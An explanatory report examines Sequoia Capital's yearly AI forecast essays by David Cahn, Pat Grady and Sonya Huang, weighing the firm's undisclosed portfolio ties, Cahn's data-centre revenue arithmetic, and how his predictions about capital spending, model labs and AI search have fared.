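# Sequoia Capital's Year-Ahead Essays on AI

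## Who writes the essays, and what does Sequoia stand to gain?

Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm based in Menlo Park, California. It opened in 1972 and made early investments in Apple, Google and Nvidia. Around each New Year since January 2024, its partners have published essays on where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading. The essays cover how much companies will spend on AI, which businesses will do well and, more recently, how close the field is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. There is no agreed test for it, and two of the partners use their own, looser definition.

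A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies, mainly with other people's money. Most of these companies return little or nothing, and the firm hopes that a few will grow enormously. Pat Grady, one of the authors, writes in his Sequoia Capital profile that most of the money Sequoia invests comes from universities, foundations and other nonprofits. A venture firm profits when a portfolio company (one in which it holds shares) sells itself or lists on a stock exchange, which can take a decade. The partners then typically keep about a fifth of the gain, on top of a yearly management fee. Until then, a holding is worth whatever the next investors will pay for it, and for an AI company that price depends heavily on what they expect of AI. A partner who publishes a forecast about AI is therefore also writing about the price of the firm's own holdings.

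### Four essays, two sets of authors

The main essays are these:

- *AI in 2024*, by David Cahn, January 2024. Cahn argued that the excitement of 2023 rested on a false belief that the hard problems were over, and that 2024 would be a year of exploration.
- *AI in 2025*, by Cahn, December 2024. The foundations were now in place, with five leading model developers and many data centres under construction, and 2025 would sort the ideas that work from the ones that don't.
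- *AI in 2026: A Tale of Two AIs*, by Cahn, December 2025. Data centres and AGI would both run late, while customers kept taking up AI quickly.
- *2026: This is AGI*, by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, January 2026. AGI had already arrived, in the form of long-horizon agents: AI systems that work through a task of many steps by themselves, correcting their mistakes as they go.

Two of the four essays came out in December, so "AI in 2025" dates from 2024, and anyone checking it has to start from what Cahn could have known then. A January 2026 reprint gives the last essay's date as 14 January.

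Cahn came to Sequoia in early 2023 from Coatue, another investment firm. Axios' *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023) described him as a 27-year-old with degrees in finance and computer science who had already made a number of AI investments. At Sequoia he became known for a series of pieces on whether AI companies can earn enough to pay for their data centres. Sequoia Capital's series page groups them under the title "AI's $600B Question". His yearly forecasts draw on those calculations. Grady and Huang present "This is AGI" as a sequel to their own earlier essay about reasoning models, and they never mention Cahn's.

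In December 2025 Cahn reported a new consensus in Silicon Valley that AGI would come in the 2030s at the earliest, but in January 2026 Grady and Huang wrote, "AGI is here, now." Part of the gap comes from their different definitions of AGI. Still, the firm evidently lets its partners contradict each other in public, so neither view can be attributed to Sequoia as a whole. Grady does outrank the other two, having run the firm with Alfred Lin since a change of leadership in November 2025, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*.

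### What Sequoia owns

Sequoia has held shares in OpenAI since 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sequoia's page on OpenAI lists four partners who look after the investment, including Grady and Huang. The firm also holds shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming agent that Grady and Huang featured prominently in "This is AGI". They wrote that Claude Code and other coding agents had crossed a threshold of capability in the preceding weeks. Five days later, The Next Web's *Sequoia's big bet on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Sequoia was preparing to join an Anthropic funding round of $25 billion or more, at a valuation of $350 billion. Investors seldom settle a deal of that size in five days, so Sequoia was very probably considering the investment when the essay was published.

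Later sources support the report. Sequoia Capital's profile of Sonya Huang gives 2026 as the year the firm first partnered with Anthropic. On 28 May Anthropic (2026) announced a further round of $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and named Sequoia as one of four lead investors, with Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer and Greenoaks. Anthropic said that $15 billion of the money came from hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest data centres), including $5 billion from Amazon, but gave no figure for Sequoia or the other lead investors. It put its run-rate revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) above $47 billion. In February the company was valued at $380 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*. Excluding the new money, shares bought in February had risen to about 2.4 times their original value in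 under four months.

Venture firms used to avoid investing in direct competitors, because a partner close to one company learns things that its rival would like to know. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) treated such overlapping investments as a break with that custom. A firm with shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic has less reason to use its essays to promote one laboratory over the others, and more reason to want the whole field to look valuable.

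### The "hire" list

The clearest conflict of interest is in "This is AGI". Grady and Huang propose that one sign of AGI is being able to hire an agent as one would hire a person. They say readers can already hire GPT-5.2, Claude, Grok or Gemini, then give further examples, some not yet available. Eight of these further examples come from startups, and Sequoia's website has a page for each one.

| Startup | Job that Grady and Huang give its agents | What Sequoia's pages show |
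|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Medical specialist | Partnered 2024 |
| Harvey | Associate in a law firm | Partnered 2023 |
| XBOW | Penetration tester (finds security holes by attacking) | Investment announcement |
| Traversal | Engineer who keeps software running | Partnered 2024 |
| Day AI | Sales staff | Partnered 2023 |
| Juicebox | Recruiter | Partnered 2025 |
| Harmonic | Mathematician | Company page |
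| Ricursive | Chip designer | Investment announcement |

The dates come from the profiles of Grady and of David Cahn, who handles Juicebox, and from Sequoia Capital's page on Traversal. The evidence for XBOW and Ricursive is in the announcements *Partnering with XBOW* and *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Harmonic is the weakest case, since the evidence is a company page in Sequoia Capital's site index. That index also includes Apple and Cisco, so a page there shows that Sequoia invested at some point, but not what it still owns. Even so, Sequoia has invested in all eight companies. The index also has pages for the makers of all four chatbots, including Google.

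Grady and Huang write "We are investors" to explain, modestly, why they won't attempt a technical definition of AGI, but they don't tell the reader that Sequoia has invested in the companies on the list. Sequoia isn't hiding anything, since its holdings are easy to find online and most founders will know them. But a general reader would take the list for a survey of the market, when it is closer to a selection from Sequoia's portfolio. A stock analyst who published such a list would ordinarily have to disclose the financial interest.

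An innocent explanation is that investors know their own companies best and so use them as examples. Several smaller ties in the essay fit this. One of the three products that Grady and Huang praise for good engineering around the model belongs to Factory, another Sequoia company. The ten people they thank for reading drafts include Noam Brown and Isa Fulford of OpenAI, and Harrison Chase, whose company LangChain is a Sequoia investment that the firm's page on Chase assigns to Huang. In the essay's main story, an agent finds a startup someone to hire by searching the staff of competitors, two of which (Temporal and LangChain) are in Sequoia's portfolio. This story is unlikely to have been planned as an advertisement, because it shows an agent recruiting from Sequoia's own companies.

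Still, three of the eight companies were raising money around the time two Sequoia partners presented them as examples of AGI, and Sequoia invested in all three rounds. Ricursive had launched with a valuation of $750 million. Less than two months later, on 26 January, twelve days after the essay appeared, it announced a $300 million round at $4 billion, as VKTR (2026) reported; Latham & Watkins (2026), the company's lawyers, name Sequoia among the investors. Day AI raised $20 million in a round led by Sequoia, on 2 February according to The Biggish. XBOW raised $120 million in March, again with Sequoia taking part, according to Northzone's *Partnering with XBOW to scale autonomous offensive security* (2026). None of this shows that the essay raised any company's valuation, and the negotiations had probably begun before it appeared.

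Cahn had done something similar a year earlier, on a smaller scale. In "AI in 2025" he predicted that each profession would get its own AI search engine, naming Harvey for lawyers, OpenEvidence for doctors and Glean for searching company documents. Sequoia has invested in all three. Readers could not have looked up the OpenEvidence investment at the time. Grady's profile dates the partnership to 2024, but OpenEvidence (2025) announced Sequoia's investment only on 19 February 2025, about two months after Cahn's essay.

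### Writing for founders

Venture firms compete for the chance to invest, and the best founders can choose among them. The Information describes how Sequoia courted Etched, a chip startup it had turned down in 2023, when the founders were still students. Grady, Huang and a former head of the firm flew with one of the founders, another partner hosted him at home, and Lin took a delegation to inspect the chip designs. An essay that makes a partner look perceptive about AI is an easier way to get a founder's attention.

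Most of the essays address founders directly. Cahn closes both "AI in 2024" and "AI in 2025" by asking anyone building "a visionary company" to write to him, and gives his email address. Grady and Huang include a section on the implications for founders, with questions to ask about their products and prices, and end with a call to "saddle up". "A Tale of Two AIs" has no such invitation, though its last lines are about founders' hunger to win. Grady and Huang presented the same themes in April at an event that Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) describes as a gathering of more than 150 founders and researchers.

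The four essays have almost nothing on safety, misuse or job loss, which is less surprising given that a founder deciding what to build wants to know what AI can do and what customers will pay for. Grady and Huang concede that agents invent facts, lose track and sometimes rush off in the wrong direction, but they treat these as faults that engineers will fix. They list a recruiter, a law-firm associate and several kinds of sales staff whose work an agent can do, but don't discuss what happens to the people in those jobs. Layoffs come up once, when the agent in their story treats cuts at a company as a sign that one of its employees might be open to an offer. XBOW's agents attack computer systems with the owners' consent. The essays don't mention what similar agents might do without that consent, although Sequoia gave the growing volume of attacks as a reason for investing in the company.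 Cahn discusses labour mainly as a shortage of skilled workers to build data centres.

The authors know about these subjects. Huang writes in her profile that "AI is a hated technology outside Silicon Valley" and that founders have to work for customers' trust. A forecast should cover that hostility because it could slow the adoption that all three authors expect, as could a serious accident or a new law. Readers of the essays get no sense of how likely any of these is.

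### Cahn's bubble, and who pays for it

Grady and Huang can fairly be called optimists. Huang calls herself one, and also "very AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is near. Cahn is harder to classify. In *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, he called AI a bubble close to its tipping point and said it was a delusion to think that everyone would get rich because AGI was coming tomorrow. He was criticising capital expenditure (CapEx), or spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. Most of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

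In Cahn's account, companies that build too many data centres will have to rent out computing power cheaply. That hurts those who paid for the buildings and chips, but helps startups, which buy computing power and seldom produce it. In "AI in 2025" Cahn called the overbuilding in effect a subsidy from the large technology companies to everybody else in AI. His warning of a bubble is therefore also a case for founding a startup, and readers who accept it may become more interested in talking to Sequoia, which funds startups.

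That doesn't make the argument wrong, and it suits the firm less than it seems to. Cahn wrote that the harm would fall mainly on investors, and Sequoia is one. A crash in AI spending would lower the value of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which need huge amounts of capital and could not count on raising it in a panic. His later view that AGI would slip to the 2030s can't have made shares in those companies easier to sell either. His distinction between buyers and producers of computing power has also become less clear for Sequoia, which eventually invested in the chip maker Etched. In August 2026, Dina (2026), in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and 'reindustrialization'*, reported that the firm had committed $10 billion to AI and physical industry, including energy. Cahn's warning has become more awkward for his employer over time, which is some evidence of his independence.

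### Money at risk

Sequoia's defenders can reasonably reply that an investor who is wrong about AI loses money, while a commentator loses little. Grady says in his profile that if Sequoia does badly, people miss out on scholarships and cancer research. Investors also see things outsiders can't, such as private companies' accounts and unreleased products. Huang met OpenAI's team when it had no product, and Sequoia's 2021 purchase was in effect an early forecast backed by money.

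There is some evidence that the partners mean what they write. In September 2026 Grady recorded a briefing for the investment committee of Boston College, his old university. According to a newsletter, *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026), he repeated the published claim that AGI had arrived, and dated it to November 2025. He also said that the valuations of startups in seven recent Sequoia deals had risen about 31-fold on average within a month, a figure outsiders rarely see. But the committee manages an endowment, and Sequoia gets its money from endowments, so Grady had reason to excite the committee, just as he did founders.

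Having money at risk is limited evidence of what Sequoia expects, because a venture investment is a lopsided bet. The most Sequoia can lose on a company is what it put in, while the gain can be thirty times that or more. Suppose a startup has a one-in-ten chance of returning thirty times the money and otherwise returns nothing. The average return is three dollars for each dollar invested, so the firm should invest even though it expects to lose its money nine times out of ten. Buying shares in OpenAI therefore shows that Sequoia thought the price was low given the chance of a large gain, but not that the partners thought AGI likely by any given date. Very little of Sequoia's private data appears in the essays, so readers have little of it to check the conclusions against.

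### Marking one's own predictions

Other investors with the same interests publish forecasts and then grade them. Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital opens *Where AI is headed in 2026* by reviewing his nine predictions for 2025. He grades five as right, three as early and one as wrong. The wrong one was that Meta's Llama models would become a common standard, as Linux did. Tomasz Tunguz, another venture investor, scores his forecasts every year and gave those for 2023 four points out of five. Both grade leniently. Garg concludes from San Francisco that robotaxis have won the public's trust, and Tunguz gives himself a full point for predicting that inflation would be tamed, while admitting that this is open to dispute. Garg also has the same conflict of interest as Sequoia, since he thanks six founders from his own portfolio for shaping his views. But he identifies them as portfolio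 founders, and readers who find his grades too generous can regrade the predictions themselves because he lists them.

Cahn's yearly essays include no such review of past forecasts. He begins "AI in 2025" by recalling that he had called 2024 the "primordial soup" year, but doesn't assess whether he was right. A year later, in "A Tale of Two AIs", he doesn't return to his forecast that CapEx would begin to stabilise in 2025. He is more careful with the revenue calculation. In "AI's $600B Question", he reworks his figure from the previous September, answers the main objection to it and defends an assumption that readers had challenged.

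## Can AI revenue repay the spending on data centres?

Cahn's revenue calculation starts from Nvidia's data-centre sales. Nvidia designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models, so these sales are a quick way to estimate total spending on AI computing. Cahn then works out how much customers would eventually have to pay for AI products to make that spending worthwhile.

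### From Nvidia's sales to $1.5 trillion

In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, Cahn assumed that Nvidia would be selling GPUs at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of that year, which he thought conservative. He also assumed that the data centre and electricity a GPU needs cost about as much as the GPU itself, which brings the total to $100 billion. He gave the company using the GPUs a 50% margin, meaning that computing takes half of its revenue. It therefore needs $200 billion from its customers to cover the $100 billion, or four times Nvidia's yearly GPU sales.

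Cahn has updated the figure three times, and *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) lists the whole series. He published that latest update in his personal newsletter, and Sequoia Capital's page for the series has no separate essay for either of the last two figures. In the table, the Nvidia figures after the first row come from halving each of his figures twice, to reverse his two doublings.

| Date | Nvidia's yearly rate of sales | With other data-centre costs | Revenue requirement |
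|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion (projected for the fourth quarter) | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Cahn also reaches $1.5 trillion by a second method. Most forecasts put the hyperscalers' data-centre CapEx for 2026 at around $750 billion, and Cahn doubles that to account for the margin. But the two methods count different things. Hyperscaler CapEx leaves out Nvidia's many other customers. In the June 2024 essay on Sequoia Capital's website, Cahn noted that the large cloud providers accounted for only about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Hyperscaler CapEx also leaves out electricity, which was the main extra cost in Cahn's first version, but it includes chips that Nvidia doesn't make, such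 as Google's TPUs. These differences happen to cancel out roughly, so the match supports little more than the order of magnitude.

Cahn's 50% margin is somewhat low. He pointed out in 2023 that it left nothing for the cloud company that owns the GPUs and rents them out. If that company kept a fifth of its rental income, the AI company would pay $125 billion for the $100 billion of computing, and the revenue required would rise from $200 billion to $250 billion. By 2026 Cahn described the same doubling of costs as covering both companies' margins, so the later figures are more lenient than they appear.

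### Lifetime revenue and annual revenue

The requirement is the revenue that one year's GPU purchases must bring in over their working life. If companies buy $50 billion of GPUs every year and each batch lasts five years, each batch has to bring in $200 billion, or $40 billion a year. In the first year only one batch is running, so the industry needs $40 billion. From the fifth year on, five batches are running and it needs $200 billion every year. The annual revenue needed therefore equals the lifetime figure only once spending has stayed level for as long as the chips last.

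Cahn's early essays relied on that special case without explaining it. In 2023 he assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion, and he called these figures "dummy assumptions". He subtracted the total from his $200 billion requirement and found a shortfall of more than $125 billion. This compares one year's revenue with a lifetime requirement, which works only if spending is steady. In June 2024 he used the same subtraction to find a $500 billion shortfall.

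Business Today's *AI's $600 billion dilemma* (2025) confused the figure further by treating the $600 billion as money investors had already put into AI, when it was money that customers had yet to pay. Cahn's running total of $3 trillion could just as easily be mistaken for the amount required for 2026 alone, but it is the sum of the requirements since the launch of ChatGPT, across all four rows of the table. He notes that a precise total would use Nvidia's actual sales over twelve months instead of run rates. That total would be somewhat smaller because sales are rising so fast.

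AI companies need much less than either number in a single year such as 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects most of its servers to last six years. If each of the four requirements is spread evenly over six years, together they come to about $520 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only four years, the figure is about $785 billion. Both estimates are somewhat high for 2026, because the last batch includes chips that Nvidia hadn't delivered when Cahn wrote.

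### Railways, rents and ageing chips

After the first essay, many readers told Cahn that GPUs were like railways, and that once the tracks were built, the trains and towns would follow. He agreed that they probably would, but replied that plenty of railway investors lost their money anyway, and that a GPU is a worse asset than a railway.

One reason Cahn gave was that data centres have little pricing power. The owner of a railway line between San Francisco and Los Angeles faces little competition, whereas many companies rent out GPUs by the hour and offer much the same service. He argued that in a business with high fixed costs and low running costs, such competition pushes prices down towards the running costs, as it does for airlines.

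Cahn was describing what happens in a glut of GPUs, and so far in 2026 there hasn't been one. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to computing bought under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock-market listing, which states that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals, so anyone with spare GPUs could evidently charge a premium. Cahn's argument currently fits AI models better than GPUs, since price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

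His other reason was that chips go out of date. Nvidia's B100, announced in 2024, was supposed to offer 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor, the H100, for 25% more money, or twice the computing per dollar. Cahn concluded that buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, and only 35% on data centres, which last longer, between seven and 40 years. If chips have a shorter life, the revenue Cahn says they must earn over their lifetime stays the same, but companies have less time to earn it. Customers still use old chips while computing is scarce, so nobody will know whether he was right about their value until supply catches up.

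Some commenters challenged the first doubling, which assumes that GPUs make up half the cost of a data centre. Cahn replied in a footnote that Nvidia had shown analysts the same proportion in October 2023. He now expects the doubling to be too small, because memory has become much more expensive, construction costs have risen, and a calculation based on Nvidia's sales leaves out the chips that Google and others design for their own use. On this point, at least, $1.5 trillion is more likely to be too low than too high.

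A better objection is that some of the return never shows up as AI revenue. Hyperscalers use part of their computing in their own products, and not all of their capital spending is for AI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers who spend on AI also buy more of its ordinary storage and networking. Cahn's comparison leaves out this income, which helps pay for the data centres. Nobody outside the companies can say how large it is.

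### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

When Cahn began the series, OpenAI reportedly had $1 billion of annual revenue, and he had to guess at nearly everyone else's. Anthropic, one of the two biggest sellers of AI models, has since made its accounts public in its stock market filing. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), and Nolan gives $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, but an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Together the two companies took in about $27 billion that quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate.

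Most of the higher revenue figures in circulation are run rates. Anthropic put its own at about $81 billion at the end of October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue, so one good month can raise the figure substantially. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion.

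The gap is wider at OpenAI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but a $10 billion quarter comes to $40 billion a year. If both figures used the same definition of revenue, OpenAI would have earned nearly $6 billion in September alone, and less per month in July and August than in the previous quarter. OpenAI is growing fast, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Comparing the companies is also awkward because Anthropic counts revenue before paying the partners that run its models, while OpenAI counts it afterwards, as the technology analyst Evans (2026) points out.

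The two companies earn $108 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the $520 billion estimated above. Other sellers narrow the gap. Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, and startups that build on Claude usually charge their customers more than they pay Anthropic. But some of the demand comes from the companies building the data centres. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic, which spends some of their investment on their cloud services, and Ehsan notes that it is hard to tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment.

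Even so, two companies now earn almost as much in a year as the $125 billion shortfall that alarmed Cahn in 2023. In the July 2026 post, he wrote that AI coding had made the route to paying for data centres clearer than when he started, and that Anthropic's growth should leave everyone "in awe". But the revenue needed to repay the spending has grown seven and a half times since 2023.

Revenue is currently growing faster than that. The two companies' combined revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters, and four more quarters at that pace would take it to about $500 billion a year. That pace would be hard to sustain. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen from about 144% to 47%, and the company warns in its filing that the growth of its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. The revenue needed would also rise in the meantime. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest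 hyperscalers will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. By Cahn's method, that would add $2 trillion to the lifetime revenue needed, or $330 billion a year for six years.

Anthropic is betting on future demand. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, eleven times its October run rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic and its shareholders will bear much of the loss, along with the owners of the data centres.

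### The spending that didn't stabilise

In "AI in 2025", which Sequoia Capital published in December 2024, Cahn predicted that the large technology companies' capital spending would begin to stabilise. He reasoned that they had secured their land and power and would spend 2025 finishing the projects they had started. Microsoft's and Google's spending already seemed to be levelling off, and Amazon's and Meta's might follow early in the year. He also thought that the companies, which watch each other closely, would welcome a chance to stop raising their spending to match one another.

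Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spent about $250 billion in 2024. Their results for 2025 add up to roughly $410 billion, and by Fitzgerald's count they expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. Spending therefore rose by more than 60% in 2025, which was forecast to be a calm year, and is expected to rise by nearly 80% in 2026. Google, one of the two companies that Cahn thought were levelling off, spent $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $51 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Not all of this is for AI, since about a third of Amazon's latest quarterly total went outside its cloud business, but the increases are still too large to fit the forecast.

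Cahn seems to have misjudged the rivalry between these companies. He had argued earlier that they were spending because none of them dared fall behind, and falling behind was no safer by the end of 2024. In July 2026 he described the year as a "material re-acceleration" and attributed it to long-horizon agents. Growth did pick up in 2026, but it had not paused in 2025.

The four companies are now straining to pay for their data centres. Their combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and CapEx) fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors are watching for signs of a return. The situation is now closer to the one Cahn warned about in 2023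 than at any time since, although the data centres have far more paying customers than they did then.

His companion forecast, that computing would keep getting cheaper in 2025, was more accurate. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of renting its Nvidia machines by up to 45%. But in January 2026 it raised its charge for reserving GPUs by about 15%, and by the autumn Anthropic was paying its premium for short-term computing. The cheap computing that Cahn had said overbuilding would bring startups lasted about a year.

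### A year of delays

"A Tale of Two AIs" contradicted the stabilisation forecast, predicting that suppliers would be unable to keep up with demand. An AI data centre takes about two years to build, so projects announced in 2024 were due in 2026. Either the new capacity would arrive and make computing cheaper, Cahn wrote, or many projects would run late. He expected delays and gave several possible causes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its CapEx by only 10%, according to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Cahn quotes. Generators and cooling units might arrive late, and there might not be enough skilled workers to finish the buildings. The telltale sign of delays would be hyperscalers storing new chips in warehouses because they had nowhere to install them.

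Evidence supports the part about TSMC. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that customers had named TSMC's chips as their bottleneck, ahead of electricity. TSMC planned to raise its capital spending from about $41 billion to between $52 billion and $56 billion, but a chip factory takes years to build, so most of that money could add little to supply in 2026.

Microsoft is the clearest case of late buildings. Fitzgerald reports that in October it cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". That confirms that some sites were late, but the cut was less than 3% of Microsoft's budget, and the cause could have been a missing generator as easily as a shortage of electricians. Higher computing prices also fit the forecast, since Cahn's reasoning implies that prices would have fallen if the new data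 centres had opened on time. But prices also rise when demand outgrows data centres that open on schedule, and demand grew enormously in 2026.

Cahn's warehouse test was a poor one because chips were already in storage when he proposed it. Around the beginning of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because he lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. Cahn published his essay the following month, so any stored chips in 2026 might have been a result of the same problem.

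Cloud revenue is better evidence against delays than record CapEx, which can include chips still sitting in a warehouse. A cloud provider can't rent out a data centre that it hasn't finished. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% from a year earlier and Google's by 103%. Higher prices may explain some of that, but growth on this scale would have been very hard without a great deal of new capacity. Some projects were late in 2026, as Cahn predicted, and chips were scarce, but the largest builders still opened data centres fast enough to sell far more computing than ever before.

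## Did the expected companies and products win?

Unlike Cahn's forecast about capital spending, his first forecast about startups named no companies and no direction, so it is harder to check. In "AI in 2024", which Sequoia Capital published in January 2024, he compared AI to the primordial soup from which life emerged. He predicted that people trying to exploit the technology quickly would lose momentum that year, and that founders willing to explore would pull ahead. These founders would stop building "AI for X" and build companies around their customers.

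Cahn borrowed the contrast from Jakub Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), who thought the field had moved from exploring to exploiting too soon. In 2023 Cahn had seen five or six startups at a time form around the same idea, each with one or two strong engineers, which he considered too few for unsolved problems. His diagnosis is sensible, but he gave no numbers, no examples of either kind of startup and no way to tell them apart.

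SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025) reports that Anysphere built Cursor by adding language models to Microsoft's open-source code editor. That looks like quick exploitation, but Cursor's run-rate revenue had passed $1 billion by November 2025. Cahn could answer that Cursor won by being customer-centred, because it understood programmers. Within a year, he was also holding up Harvey, which is AI for lawyers, and OpenEvidence, which is AI for doctors, as examples. Inflection, Adept and Character were founded by well-known researchers and were among the most exploratory startups, but he later listed all three as having dropped out in 2024 from the race to build the biggest models. The best evidence for his view is OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model released in September 2024, which came out of long research. If the forecast can be scored at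 all, it leans wrong for startups. Cahn evidently still likes it, since he called the debate "now more relevant than ever" when he reposted the essay, which Sequoia Capital had first published.

### Five finalists, all American

"AI in 2025" is easier to check. Cahn named five "finalists" that had built a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five had used much the same method, with as much data and as many GPUs as they could get. He expected their strategies to diverge now, with some pulling ahead and others falling behind. He didn't say which, so the prediction could hardly fail. He did name a particular strength for each company, and those strengths have fared very differently.

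Cahn named talent as Anthropic's strength, and Anthropic has gained the most. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, by which time it had overtaken OpenAI. Whether talent explains this rise is less clear. Cahn cited three researchers who had moved there from OpenAI, and one of them, John Schulman, left in February 2025. Good researchers surely helped, but the product customers bought in quantity was help with programming, which Cahn didn't connect with Anthropic.

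Cahn named brand as OpenAI's strength. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and has since passed a billion, so the brand has held up with the public. Cahn thought OpenAI might widen its lead if success came to depend on consumer awareness and on sales to companies. But companies were quite willing to buy from a laboratory whose products most of their staff had never used at home. OpenAI has been winning some of these companies back, and Mills reported that its enterprise sales more than doubled between July and late September 2026.

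Cahn's best call was probably that Google's strength was vertical integration. Google designs its own chips (TPUs), builds its own data centres and trains its own models. In October 2025 Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, agreed to use up to a million TPUs. As of late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI make the strongest public models.

xAI was the fastest builder of data centres, having assembled a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in record time. It has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and ServerNews' *SpaceXAI купила Cursor за $60 млрд* (2026) names the combined business as the buyer of Cursor. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026 and valued Cursor at $60 billion, paid entirely in shares, as Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reported. Cursor expected to gain "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", according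 to Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*. So the building went well. But Cahn had tied xAI's prospects to the idea that scale is all a company needs, and a company with that many GPUs still thought it worth $60 billion to acquire a product that programmers already used.

Meta's strength was its open-source Llama models, which anyone could download. Cahn thought this would help Meta if progress at the frontier slowed, because it could then give a very large number of people models nearly as good as the best. Progress didn't slow, and Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a training-data company, and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory.

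Open models spread anyway, but the most important ones were increasingly Chinese, and Cahn's list included no Chinese company. In January 2025, weeks after his essay, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed so many GPUs. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of R1's base model cost under $6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Moonshot, a Beijing startup, followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, with Kimi among the leaders, and they were months behind the best closed models.

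Cahn could have foreseen some of this. DeepSeek and Alibaba had both released capable open models during 2024, and DeepSeek previewed R1 in November. His reasoning largely excluded them because he expected the next round of models to need about ten times as much computing, which only the richest companies could buy. That still describes the very top of the field fairly well, but it doesn't account for how quickly others can follow. A startup that can download a model a few months behind the best has less reason to care which finalist wins.

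### Did AI search split by profession?

Cahn's second forecast for 2025 was that AI search would spread and that the search market, which Google had long held almost alone, might split by profession. Investors were already using Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose with links to its sources. He argued that a doctor and a patient who type the same question need different answers, that lawyers need case law a general search engine may not hold, and that accountants and journalists like their results laid out differently. People's needs at home are much alike, so he imagined office workers using at least two AI search engines a day, one for work and one for everything else.

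AI search spread. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, found that people sought information in about 24% of messages by mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Google put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary links, and said in July 2025 that they reached two billion people a month.

General search did not fragment. Google's search revenue grew by about 15% in the third quarter of 2025, despite the Wall Street Journal headline Cahn had quoted, "Googling is for Old People". Perplexity answered 780 million queries in May 2025, according to its chief executive. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, over 500 times Perplexity's rate. ChatGPT is the only new rival of comparable size, and like Google it takes questions on any subject.

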